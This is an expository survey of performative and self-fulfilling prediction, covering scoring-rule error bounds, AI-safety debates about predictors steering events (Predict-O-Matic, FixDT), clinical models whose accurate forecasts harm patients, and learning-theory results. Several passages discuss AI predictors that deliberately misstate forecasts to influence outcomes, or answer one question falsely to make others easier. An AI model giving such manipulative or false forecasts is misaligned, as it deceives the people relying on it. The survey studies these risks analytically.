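The general bound of Oesterheld and colleagues has the same three parts. For any number of outcomes, the distance between the announced and true probabilities is at most the strength of the forecast's influence, times the steepness of G, divided by the curvature of G. Influence gives the forecaster a means of changing the outcome and steepness gives her a reason to. Curvature determines how much she loses by misreporting. (If the best announcement is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than the formula gives, but not larger.)

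If r has a slope of at most L, the error in the optimal yes-or-no forecast is at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22L under the logarithmic one. So even if changing the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by only a tenth of a point, the optimal forecast may still be off by five points under the quadratic score. The optimal forecast can be further from the fixed point than from the true probability, because announcing it also moves the true probability. When L is below 1, the bound on its distance from the fixed point is the error bound multiplied by 1/(1 − L).

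Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with the quadratic score. They drew 1,000 linear response functions at random and stopped 52 runs that had not finished after two minutes. In the 948 completed runs, the mean distance between the optimal forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, which is equivalent to, for example, overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. The distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The mean distance between the optimal forecast and the fixed point was 0.152.

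These averages depend on how the simulation drew its responses. It assigned a separate random distribution of outcomes to each of the five possible announcements of certainty, so most of the simulated forecasters had a great deal of influence, more than most real forecasters have. The errors also tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from an even spread over the outcomes, and this distance predicted the size of the error better than the strength of the influence did. The bound shows why, since under the quadratic score G is flat at an even spread and gets steeper away from it.

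### A rule that works for two outcomes but not three

A designer can make the error as small as she likes by choosing G so that the ratio G′/G″ is small. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K for every p, so the error is at most L/K. In the bank run, the slope of r never exceeds 1.25, so K = 125 guarantees an error of at most one percentage point. The best announcement under this rule is about 0.913, and the true probability is then about 0.908.

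That is nearly honest, but it is the worst of the three accurate forecasts for the bank. With G(p) = e^(−125p), the best announcement is about 0.095, with a true probability of 0.098. Both rules give the same guarantee of honesty, but the first produces a run nine times as often. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when a yes-or-no forecast has several fixed points, a strictly proper rule always gives the best expected score to either the highest or the lowest, because G bends upwards. The designer's choice of rule therefore determines which of the two is favoured, even if she doesn't intend it to.

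The exponential rule is also hard to use. The expected loss in score from a small misreport is proportional to G″, so with K = 125 it is about a billion times as large at a true probability of 2/3 as at 1/2. A human expert would need a fortune at stake at 2/3 and almost nothing at 1/2, and an AI system trained on such scores might never learn to make good forecasts near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect. For a given amount of influence, the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

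With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response with a given L. For three outcomes, G can be pictured as the height of a landscape over the triangle of possible forecasts. If the true probabilities move uphill when the forecaster moves her announcement sideways, along a contour line, she gains in proportion to the steepness. The trade-off that limits this move is the landscape's upward curvature in the sideways direction. For a given steepness, this curvature is large only where the contour line bends tightly. Contours can bend tightly all the way round only if they are small loops near the lowest point, and most of the triangle is too far from that point to lie on such loops. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, so the difficulty doesn't arise. Oesterheld and colleagues show that as L becomes small, the unavoidable error shrinks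 no faster than L.

Another approach is to stop rewarding forecasts for influencing outcomes. The training procedure treats the observed outcomes as given and adjusts the forecast only towards what would have scored better on them. This uses the first term of the rate of change and drops the second. Oesterheld and colleagues show that with this objective, training doesn't push a forecast away from a fixed point, however many outcomes there are. They consider such a system safer because its forecasts are honest and it doesn't select a fixed point to serve any goal. The fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts.

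### Does ordinary training look for fixed points?

Writers on AI safety have argued about which of these two kinds of optimisation a powerful AI predictor would perform. In one argument, a model learns to predict video from an AI laboratory whose staff read its predictions. Bob, who works there, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce Bob, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. Both predictions are self-fulfilling, and according to the argument, training would favour whichever future was easier to predict. A system trained only to predict would then steer events towards predictable outcomes, much as an agent steers towards a goal.

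The person who proposed this argument later withdrew it. Suppose the model predicts the quarrel 70% of the time and the reconciliation 30%, and each comes true whenever the model predicts it. Then 70% of the training data show a quarrel, which matches the rate at which the model already predicts one. Training improves the model's predictions of the details of each future, but doesn't shift the proportions towards the more predictable one.

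Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, explored the same question in a short story about Predict-O-Matic, a machine that answers any question about the future. An intern worries that several answers may be self-fulfilling and that the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened. The answers might then settle at a fixed point, or they might keep cycling.

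John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would be harmless by default. Its model of the world might include a device that makes predictions, but ordinary training would not teach it that the device is itself. Evan Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent the predictor.

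Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the answer depended on the training data. If the data are fixed in advance, the machine's predictions can't affect them, so training doesn't favour self-fulfilling answers. If the machine makes predictions in the real world and learns from what happens, models that take their own influence into account will do better. John_Maxwell answered that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

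Finnveden's distinction is more useful because it concerns something developers can control. But live data are not enough to produce a system that seeks influence, because the method of updating also matters. Suppose the newspaper's system announces 0.95 and the true probability of a run is 0.928. An update that treats the observed runs as given lowers the forecast towards 0.9. A search that tries several forecasts and keeps the one with the best record raises it to 1. Finnveden expected a trial-and-error search to end up looking for fixed points, but the results of Oesterheld and colleagues imply that it would usually end at a somewhat false forecast.

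A predictor can also reach a self-fulfilling answer without any search or model of itself. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to John_Maxwell, described a machine that predicts A or B in each round. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The machine treats A as having a fixed probability, estimates that probability from past rounds, and predicts A with that probability. If it predicts A in a share x of the rounds, A happens in only 0.99x of them, so its estimate drifts down to zero, the only self-consistent share, and it ends up predicting B every time.

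John_Maxwell came to a similar view in a sequel, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. If people keep asking the machine the same question, and each new answer takes account of how they responded to the last one, the answers can move towards a fixed point. Two machines that have no information about themselves could do the same by predicting each other. His remedy is to have the machine predict what would happen if everyone ignored its prediction. This removes the circularity, but in the election with a bandwagon effect, the machine would announce 55%, which is wrong if voters read it. The method works best for predictions that stay private, or for questions about what would happen if the reader took a particular action.

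### Choosing what to believe

If several forecasts would be accurate, one could also let the predictor choose the one with the best consequences. Demski's fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) does this. It represents an agent's beliefs as a map from probabilities to probabilities, which is the agent's own model of r. The agent must adopt a fixed point of the map, meaning probabilities it expects to be accurate if it adopts them. If there are several, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility. A newspaper that followed FixDT and wanted to avoid bank runs would publish 0.1.

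FixDT doesn't even need a separate notion of action. Suppose a robot's motor switches on when the robot is confident that it will, and stays off when the robot is confident that it won't. Either belief would be accurate, so choosing between them amounts to choosing whether to move.

Demski's own doubts are about learning. Suppose the newspaper considers two hypotheses, the true r and a false response, 0.5p + 0.45, whose only fixed point is 0.9. If the false hypothesis gets enough weight, 0.1 no longer looks self-consistent, and the newspaper publishes 0.9. Runs then happen 90% of the time, as both hypotheses imply, so the evidence never counts against the false one. Demski offers this as a reason for pessimism rather than a proof that FixDT can't work.

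People also disagree about whether a predictor should make such choices at all. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally have an AI predictor that does not consider how to influence the world. A predictor that chooses needs goals, and those goals might be wrong. But in the bank run, something has to determine whether the forecast is 0.1 or 0.9, and a predictor without goals leaves this to chance.

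Philosophers have also asked what a rational person should believe when her beliefs affect the facts. In 2013 Hilary Greaves discussed the case of Bob, who is about to leap across a chasm and whose chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Here r(p) = p, so every degree of confidence is accurate. If Bob maximises his expected quadratic score, he should be certain of either success or failure, and both score equally well. If he instead treats the facts as fixed each time he revises his belief, and stops when no revision would improve his expected score, he may stay at any level of confidence. Neither approach requires him to believe that he will succeed, but FixDT does because it takes into account that he wants to live.

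In another of her cases, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague is guilty of embezzlement. The colleague is good at predicting what she believes, and if he expects her to believe he is guilty, he is likely to have scrambled the files she will read. Suppose he always scrambles them if she is sure he is guilty and never does if she is sure he is innocent. If Charlie is sure he is innocent, she loses two points of quadratic score on the question of his guilt. But each unscrambled file lets her be certain and score 1, while a scrambled file would leave her at 50% with a score of 0.5. With more than four files, the false belief raises her total score. Most people would say this gives her a reason to want to believe he is innocent, but no reason to believe it. An AI system scored on its total accuracy over many questions would face the same trade-off, and might answer one question falsely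 to make the others easier.

Michael Caie, also in 2013, examined beliefs with no fixed point. Consider the sentence "My confidence in this sentence is at most one half." It is true if the believer's confidence is ½ or less and false otherwise. A bank run under the all-or-nothing deposit guarantee responds to forecasts in the same way. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the total squared error in the believer's confidence in the sentence and in its negation. If the two must add up to 1, as the laws of probability require, the best choice is ½ for each. The sentence is then true, and the total error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But a confidence of ½ in the sentence and 0 in its negation has a total error of only 0.25. Caie concluded that pursuing accuracy can conflict with the laws of probability.

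### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors often act on predictions, and hospitals judge prediction models mainly by their accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients most likely to benefit.

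Accuracy checks might miss this. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 patients of each kind, and that 60 of those with slow tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it, so 20 more patients die within six months under the new policy. A common measure of a model's accuracy is the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the group with the worse predictions now does even worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved.

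van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC doesn't fall after deployment. This differs from being a fixed point, since the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, of whom only 20% now survive. But if the hospital refits the model to the new data, it will predict 20%. The patients will still go without radiotherapy, and the prediction will be accurate. If the hospital gave radiotherapy to everyone with a predicted survival above 30%, then 20% and 40% would both be accurate predictions for these patients, and the choice between them would decide whether 20 people lived.

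Conversely, a model can score worse because it helps patients. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for half of a population and 10% for the other half, and doctors then give the high-risk half a drug that cuts their risk to 15%. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital might withdraw the model for poor performance even though using it prevents heart attacks.

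Calibration doesn't show whether a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, it made no difference to patients' outcomes, because either their treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. A loss of calibration after deployment can therefore indicate that the model changed something, but not whether the change was good. Their theorems cover a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They also simulated treatments that were beneficial on average, and in some cases where using the model harmed patients, its AUC rose by more than 0.1.

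*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a prediction could persist after the facts that justified it have changed. Its example is venovenous ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. Suppose a hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in this group. Without ECMO, their survival may get worse, which seems to confirm the prediction. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't see this in its records, because none of these patients receives the treatment.

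A prediction may raise a moral problem even if it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome to match the prediction from those that change only how the outcome comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient because they predict that she will die. If she would have died anyway, the prediction didn't change the outcome, but her death now follows from the doctors' decision. The records would look the same if continued life support would have saved her.

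To find out whether a model helps, a hospital has to compare patients' outcomes with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and withholds it from others. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the effect of using the model, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

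## Can a learner find self-consistent predictions by trying them out?

A forecaster who doesn't know r can still announce a prediction and watch what happens. Michael's *Introspective Forecasting* shows that a wrong prediction reveals little, but it also describes a way to learn from such experiments. The learner announces random predictions, learns a model of how the world responds, and then searches that model for a fixed point.

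### Writing the prediction into the state

The navigation service described earlier forecasts which of three roads, A, B or C, will be the most congested. In Michael's model, a state s is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the weather, the roadworks, the position of every car and the text on the drivers' screens. The *dynamics* t is a function that maps each state to the next one, here the state an hour later. A *feature* f is a function that maps each state to a label, here the name of the most congested road. L is the set of possible labels, and |L| is the number of labels, here 3.

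The *recorder*, written ⊕, is the rule for writing a prediction into a state. For example, s ⊕ A is the state s with "A" shown on the drivers' screens. A recorder can lose information. It is *degenerate* if it records only that the service has made a forecast, as when the screens show "heavy traffic ahead" whichever road the service names. It is *trivial* if it never changes the state (s ⊕ l = s for every label l), so the forecast stays private.

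The response function of a state s is then

r_s(l) = f(t(s ⊕ l)).

We write the label l into s, let the world run for an hour, and read off the road that jams. The learner has to find a hypothesis h, a rule that gives a prediction for every state, such that

h(s) = f(t(s ⊕ h(s)))

for as many states as possible. The hypothesis appears on both sides, so the equation doesn't directly give the right prediction.

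This is the last of three learning problems that build on one another. Michael had already studied the first in *Causal Learnability* (2011), for agents that need to know what state an action will lead to.

| Notion | What the learner predicts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Causal learnability | The whole next state | h(s) = t(s) |
| Extrospective learnability | One feature of the next state, without affecting it | h(s) = f(t(s)) |
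| Introspective learnability | One feature of the next state, after announcing the prediction | h(s) = f(t(s ⊕ h(s))) |

The first two problems always have a perfect hypothesis, because we can define h as whatever the right-hand side gives, but the third may not have one.

### The limit on accuracy

Michael describes prediction as a game against an opponent called Nature. The predictor chooses the feature and the recorder. Nature then chooses the dynamics and the probability distribution D from which states are drawn, and the predictor tries to find a good h. Nature can make every h wrong all the time if the recorder distinguishes at least two labels in some state and the feature can take both values.

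To prove this, let s₀ be a state in which the screens show A and B differently, and let D produce s₀ every evening. Choose one state in which A is the most congested road and another in which B is. Let t send s₀ ⊕ B to the state where A jams, and every other state to the one where B jams. Then A jams if the service announces B, B jams if it announces A, and either A or B jams if it announces C. All three forecasts are wrong, so h has an error rate of 100%.

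This confirms the intuition that an opponent who hears a forecast can defeat it, but only if Nature is free to choose such a t. Real traffic follows its own dynamics, which may make every forecast wrong on some evenings and not on others. The *realizability degree*, written 1 − α, is the probability that a state drawn from D has at least one fixed point, and so allows a correct forecast. On the remaining share α of evenings, whatever the service announces will be wrong, so no hypothesis can be right more than 1 − α of the time. A hypothesis that announces a fixed point whenever there is one reaches this limit.

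For a rough benchmark of α, suppose that traffic responds to announcements without any pattern, so that each of the 27 possible response functions for three roads is equally likely. A given announcement then fails with probability 2/3, and all three fail with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. With many roads, this figure rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. So even without a pattern, a self-consistent forecast exists in more than 60% of states, but a random guess among |L| labels is self-consistent only one time in |L| on average.

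A forecaster can sometimes avoid the limit by predicting the outcome separately for each action that might be taken. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers an epidemic version of the all-or-nothing deposit guarantee, in which a government takes measures exactly when the forecast probability of a wave exceeds 1/2. No single forecast is accurate, but the pair of forecasts "100% without measures, 0% with them" is accurate whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through an action that the forecaster can name in advance. A navigation service would have to make a separate forecast for every way thousands of drivers might react.

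### The definition of introspective learnability

A problem is *introspectively learnable* only if a single algorithm works for every recorder and feature, every t in a given class T of possible dynamics, and every distribution D. As in PAC learning, it must also work for any error margin ε and failure probability δ. The algorithm is given the recorder and the feature, but not t, D or α.

In each round of training, the algorithm receives a state s from D, chooses a label l, and sees the whole next state t(s ⊕ l). It can't replay the same evening with a different label. Eventually it must stop and return a hypothesis h. With probability at least 1 − δ, h must be right in at least a fraction 1 − α − ε of states. For example, if α = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, no service could be right on more than 80% of evenings, and the learned one must be right on at least 75%.

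Michael also requires the algorithm to run in time polynomial in |L|, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − α), and in the lengths of the descriptions of states, features, dynamics and hypotheses. The term 1/(1 − α) allows the algorithm more time when accurate forecasts are rare.

The allowance for describing hypotheses is too generous, however. The definition lets h be any function from states to labels, and describing an arbitrary function requires listing a label for every state. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. With that much time, an algorithm could try every label in every common state and write down what worked, without learning anything general. The speed requirement is therefore only meaningful without this allowance, which Michael's own algorithm doesn't need.

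### Learning from random announcements

Michael's algorithm learns from every forecast it tries, including those that don't come true. In each round it picks a label l uniformly at random, records it, and stores the pair of s ⊕ l and the state that followed. If the service announces A and B jams, this pair doesn't show which forecast would have been right that evening, but it is still a valid example of the dynamics, because s ⊕ A did lead to that next state. Once the announcement is part of the input, t gives a fixed output for each input, so ordinary supervised learning applies.

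A causal learning algorithm then uses the pairs to produce a model g that approximates t. On a new evening, the service writes each label l in turn into a copy of the state, without announcing it, and computes f(g(s ⊕ l)). It announces the first label for which f(g(s ⊕ l)) = l, or an arbitrary label if there is none. Michael's main theorem is that this procedure works whenever the class T is causally learnable. That condition is demanding, since his earlier paper on causal learnability reported strong negative results and only some special cases in which learning is possible.

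The model g has to be more accurate than the final forecasts. Suppose each state that has a fixed point has one that comes first in the list of labels. The forecasts depend on g being right about that label, but a random announcement hits it in only a share (1 − α)/|L| of training rounds. In the worst case, all of g's errors fall within this share. An overall error of η then becomes an error of η|L|/(1 − α) where it matters. To keep that below ε, the learner needs

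η ≤ ε(1 − α)/|L|.

With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.2, this is 0.05 × 0.8/2 = 0.02 for two labels and 0.05 × 0.8/10 = 0.004 for ten. With N = 1,000 candidate dynamics and an allowed failure risk of δ = 0.01, the formula (1/η)·ln(N/δ) gives 576 rounds for two labels and 2,879 for ten, compared with 231 for ordinary supervised learning.

Michael's proof omits one way g can make the search fail. Suppose that on some evening announcing A would jam B, and announcing B would also jam B. The first true fixed point is B, and g may be correct for B. But if g wrongly implies that announcing A would jam A, the search stops at A and the service makes a false forecast. So g has to be correct for the other labels too.

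The theorem holds with the error that Michael specified, which we can show with a different count. If g is wrong for a share η of random pairs of evening and label, then it is wrong for an average of η|L| labels per evening. The share of evenings on which g is wrong for at least one label can't exceed this average. With ten labels and η = 0.004, g therefore gives the whole response function correctly on at least 96% of evenings, and on those evenings its fixed points are the true ones.

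This count shows that η = ε/|L| is enough, which is 0.005 for ten labels. This looser requirement simplifies the algorithm because the learner doesn't need to know α at all. In the published version, the learner doesn't know α and has to find a suitable bound on it by repeated attempts, as algorithms for noisy data do with an unknown noise rate.

### The cost of having many labels

The number of labels also limits how fast any other algorithm can be. Suppose D always produces the same state and exactly one of 1,000 labels is a fixed point. If every failed announcement leads to the same few outcomes, the learner can rule out only the label it tried, so it has to try about 900 labels to find the fixed point with 90% probability. Michael uses this argument to prove that the running time must grow at least in proportion to |L|.

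The argument assumes that the labels are unrelated, which is not true of prices. If the response to a price forecast is continuous, a fixed point exists, and the learner can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. With 1,000 possible prices, this takes about ten trials instead of 900, as long as the same situation recurs. Michael suggests that other kinds of structure in the labels might similarly reduce the number of trials, but he leaves this to future work.

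### Must the dynamics be learnable?

The algorithm learns the dynamics, but this isn't always necessary. If the only available feature is constant, such as whether the city has any roads, the service can answer correctly every time without knowing anything about traffic. The problem is then introspectively learnable even if nobody could learn t.

Michael shows that such cases depend on features that contain too little information about the state. He defines the *invertibility dimension* of a set of features as the smallest number d of them from which one can reconstruct the whole state. If a state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts and each feature gives one of them, d is 20. If all the features are constant, d is infinite, because no number of them is enough.

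When d is finite, a learner that can predict every feature can also learn the dynamics. If d is 20, for example, we can run 20 copies of the introspective learner, one for each feature, each with an error margin of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Their predictions together describe the next state, and the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.05. So introspective learnability implies causal learnability, if we allow extra time that grows polynomially with d and someone supplies the right features and the rule for combining them.

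The proof uses the trivial recorder, which announces nothing. Each copy keeps its predictions private, so every state has a fixed point and α is 0. The proof can use this recorder because the definition requires success with every recorder. But a real forecaster usually has only one way of announcing predictions, and may need to learn much less. For example, if naming road A always attracts enough drivers to jam it, the service can announce A every evening and always be right, however complicated traffic is otherwise.

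### Clinical trials and bandits

Michael compares his algorithm to a randomised trial, in which doctors give each patient a randomly chosen drug. A doctor who prescribes a drug because the patient would otherwise fall ill is relying on an extrospective prediction, but she needs to know whether the patient will be well after taking it. In his terms, the prediction in a clinical trial is always "this patient will be well", and the doctors look for a recorder (a way of acting on the prediction) that makes it true. In introspective forecasting, the recorder is given and the learner looks for the right prediction in each state. It can't test every label in every state, so it has to generalise from the states it has seen.

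Michael's setting also resembles the *contextual bandit* problem, in which a learner sees a situation, chooses an action, and receives a reward for that action only. Here the action is the announcement, and the reward is 1 if the announcement comes true. But Michael's learner sees the whole next state, not just the reward. Bandit learners also usually try to lose as little reward as possible while they learn, whereas his learner is judged only on its final hypothesis and can make any number of false forecasts during training.

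The difference in feedback can greatly increase the number of guesses a learner needs. Suppose the service finds out only whether its forecast was right. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback for ordinary classification, where each case has one correct label that the guess can't change. *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013) explains that a wrong guess rules out only one label. A learner can guess at random and keep the cases it got right, but it then needs about |L| guesses for each usable example. For some problems, no method can avoid an increase of this order.

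Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, determined almost exactly how many trials a learner needs when some candidate is perfect. Their example is a new virus against which each patient responds to exactly one of the available drugs, and a trial shows only whether the drug tested was the right one. The number of patients needed depends on how many alternatives the doctors have to rule out, added up over the different kinds of patient. If there are d unrelated kinds and any of the |L| drugs might suit each, the number is about d(|L| − 1)/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm first learns to narrow the options to half the drugs for each patient, then to a quarter, and so on, so that fewer of the later trials test the wrong drug.

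If no candidate is perfect, a learner that tries out predictions can need about as few examples as one that sees every correct label, provided ε is very small. *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of examples from the order of |L|/ε² to the order of |L|⁹ + 1/ε². With ten labels, though, the new bound is lower only when ε is below about 0.0001, ignoring constant factors. The method also relies on each case having exactly one correct label. A state in a self-referential problem may have several fixed points or none, which makes the problem more like a general contextual bandit problem, where Erez and colleagues note that needing on the order of |L|/ε² examples is unavoidable.

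### Random outcomes and hidden facts

Michael's dynamics are deterministic, so the same announcement in the same state always has the same result, and his learner sees every relevant fact. Neither is true of a newspaper that forecasts bank runs, because it can't observe every depositor's mood. Suppose a hidden fact makes a run certain at half of all banks and impossible at the other half, whatever the newspaper prints. Every state then has a fixed point, so the realizability degree is 1, but the newspaper will be right only half the time because it can't see the hidden fact.

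However, the learner doesn't have to see the whole *next* state. Michael notes that similar results hold if it learns the combined map from a state to the label that follows. He lists random dynamics and partly hidden states among the extensions still to be studied.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) allows outcomes to be random. In one example, a school system predicts which students will fail to graduate and gives extra help to those at risk. As with the forecast of heart disease, only the outcome responds to the prediction. For a student with description x, the school chooses a prediction ŷ from a finite list, and the student then graduates with probability p*(x, ŷ). This probability includes the effects of facts the school can't see.

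As in Michael's algorithm, the training data come from predictions assigned uniformly at random. But the learner doesn't need to be able to learn p*, which may be arbitrarily complicated. To evaluate a decision rule, it uses only the students whose random prediction matches the one the rule would give. With ten possible predictions, this is about one student in ten, so the learner counts each of their losses ten times. This gives an unbiased estimate of how the rule would perform if the school used it.

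A single trial can therefore test every rule at once, which restores the main advantage of supervised learning. For ten possible predictions, a million candidate rules, a loss between 0 and 1, an error margin of 0.05 and a 1% risk of failure, the bound in Kim and Perdomo comes to about 1.5 million students. Testing the rules one at a time would take billions. The number of students needed for the trial still grows with the number of possible predictions, and in this bound it grows with the square of that number.

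Kim and Perdomo also show what can go wrong when a learner models the response directly. Suppose that x and ŷ are each +1 or −1, and that the chance of a good outcome is 80% if they are equal and 20% if they differ. In the trial data, neither x nor ŷ on its own is correlated with the outcome, so a standard logistic regression with a separate coefficient for each will predict 50% in every case and be useless for choosing ŷ. Their algorithm starts with a model that predicts 50% everywhere and repeatedly checks it against the trial data. Whenever the model's estimate of some rule's average loss is off by more than ε, the algorithm corrects the model for the cases and predictions involved. With ten predictions and ε = 0.05, it needs at most 4,000 corrections.

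This method finds a performatively optimal rule. In a deterministic world, a rule that is wrong as rarely as possible outputs a fixed point wherever there is one. When outcomes are random, optimal and self-consistent forecasts can differ, as they do for the bank run. The learned model can't reliably identify fixed points either, because it matches the real world on the average losses of certain rules but may be wrong about the probability in any particular case.

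The method is useful when users disagree about the goal, because the same learned model can supply a near-optimal rule for each loss in a chosen collection without a new trial. One loss might reward accuracy, for example, and another might penalise bank runs. The method doesn't apply when people change their descriptions in response to the predictor, as loan applicants may.

### Which fixed point, and at what cost?

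If a state has several fixed points, Michael's algorithm announces the one that comes first in alphabetical order. In the case of Merton's bank, either forecast would come true if announced. With the labels "fails" and "survives", the algorithm would announce "fails", and the bank would fail. If the labels were "collapses" and "carries on" instead, it would announce "carries on", and the bank would survive. Michael suggests that future learners might choose at random among all the accurate hypotheses, so that a forecaster can't use the choice to manipulate people. But a random choice would still ruin a solvent bank about half the time.

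His algorithm makes it easy to choose a better fixed point, because the learned model gives the whole response function and usually the next state. The service can list all the fixed points and, as in FixDT, announce the one with the best consequences. The accuracy guarantee stays the same, because it covers every label. The service can also follow a more cautious suggestion by Oesterheld and colleagues, to use a predictor only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable. The people who run the service then decide explicitly which consequences count as best. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a predictor left to seek accuracy might instead favour unusually stable worlds.

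Training may do more harm than a bad choice of fixed point. If the newspaper learned about bank runs by publishing probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 49% of the banks it covered would suffer a run, compared with 10% if it always published 0.1. A bandit algorithm would publish fewer harmful forecasts as it learned, but it would have to publish some first. A learner that runs no trials has to assume something about how forecasts affect outcomes, since *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows that PAC learning is impossible if a deployed model can change the data in arbitrary ways.

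## What can be learned from data collected before the predictor is deployed?

A lender that wants a new model usually has years of records. Each contains a description of an applicant, whether the applicant repaid, and perhaps the risk the old model predicted. Knowing the response function would let the lender choose its next model without experimenting on anyone, but often it can't work out the function from these records, however many it has.

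### Different responses that fit the same records

Let x be an applicant's debt as a share of income, between 0 and 1. Suppose the old model always predicted a default risk of 0.5x, the lender set interest rates accordingly, and a share 0.6x of such applicants defaulted. Let r(p) be the share that would default if the lender predicted p. The predictions may have had no effect, so that r(p) = 0.6x for every p. Or higher predictions may have led to higher interest and more defaults, with r(p) = 0.3x + 0.6p. Both formulas fit the records perfectly, because p was always 0.5x and 0.3x + 0.6(0.5x) = 0.6x. The formula r(p) = 0.9x − 0.6p also fits them perfectly, and under it a higher prediction prevents defaults.

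The three formulas disagree about every prediction the lender didn't make, including the accurate one. For an applicant with x = 0.5:

| Response function | Default rate at the old prediction, 0.25 | Accurate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| r(p) = 0.15 + 0.6p | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| r(p) = 0.45 − 0.6p | 0.30 | 0.281 |

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this problem is general. If the old model gave every applicant with the same description the same prediction, even unlimited data can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the description. The response function is then not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one candidate function fits the data. A regression with two perfectly correlated inputs fails for the same reason.

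The lender can still check whether the old model was self-consistent by comparing its predictions with the default rates that followed. It wasn't, since applicants with a predicted risk of 25% defaulted 30% of the time. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* draws the same contrast for whole models. An analyst can use the data collected under a model to verify that it is stable, but to verify that it is optimal, she has to know what data every other model would have produced.

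A lender that kept no record of its old predictions can train a new model only on descriptions and outcomes, and that model will learn the default rates that held under the old predictions. If r(p) = 0.3x + 0.6p and the lender's new predictions differ from the old ones by 20 percentage points, the learned rates will be wrong by 12 points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore urge institutions to store every prediction alongside the outcome.

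### Recovering the effect of predictions

Stored predictions are enough to identify the response r if the old model was partly random. For example, some institutions add noise to their predictions to protect privacy. If a lender did this, applicants with the same description received different predictions, and the lender can compare their outcomes. The lender learns about r only for predictions that had some chance of occurring, so noise of a few points reveals only the effect of changing a prediction by a few points. Lenders have good reasons not to add more noise, since they would be setting people's interest rates at random.

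The response can also be identifiable if the old model was more complex than the direct link between description and outcome. Suppose the old model predicted 0.5x² for debt x, and r(p) = 0.3x + 0.6p. The default rate in the records is then 0.3x + 0.3x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of debt on default is linear, the x² term must have come from the predictions, and she can recover the 0.6. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be common, because modern models tend to be more complex than the relationships they describe. But she can't confirm the linearity assumption from the records, because the data would be the same if predictions had no effect and debt alone produced a default rate of 0.3x + 0.3x².

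Finally, an analyst can use sharp cut-offs, in what economists call a regression discontinuity design. Suppose the lender labels applicants "high risk" if x is above 0.5, and the default rate jumps from 30% just below the cut-off to 38% just above it. Applicants just either side of it are nearly identical, so the label must account for the eight-point difference. To apply the result to applicants far from the cut-off, the analyst has to assume that the label adds the same amount to everyone's risk.

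When one of these conditions holds, ordinary supervised learning can estimate the response, with the old prediction as an additional input. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on US census data with simulated effects and 200,000 training cases. When none of the conditions held, adding the prediction as an input made the results worse, because the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When the predictions were noisy, more complex or rounded, the fitted model did as well as one trained on data from the new predictor. The researchers still recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because the further the new predictions are from the recorded ones, the more the conclusions depend on the assumptions.

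This method estimates the response function r, so a lender can use the result to compute either the fixed points of r or the prediction with the lowest expected loss. But the method assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns. It doesn't cover applicants who change their descriptions or drivers who delay one another.

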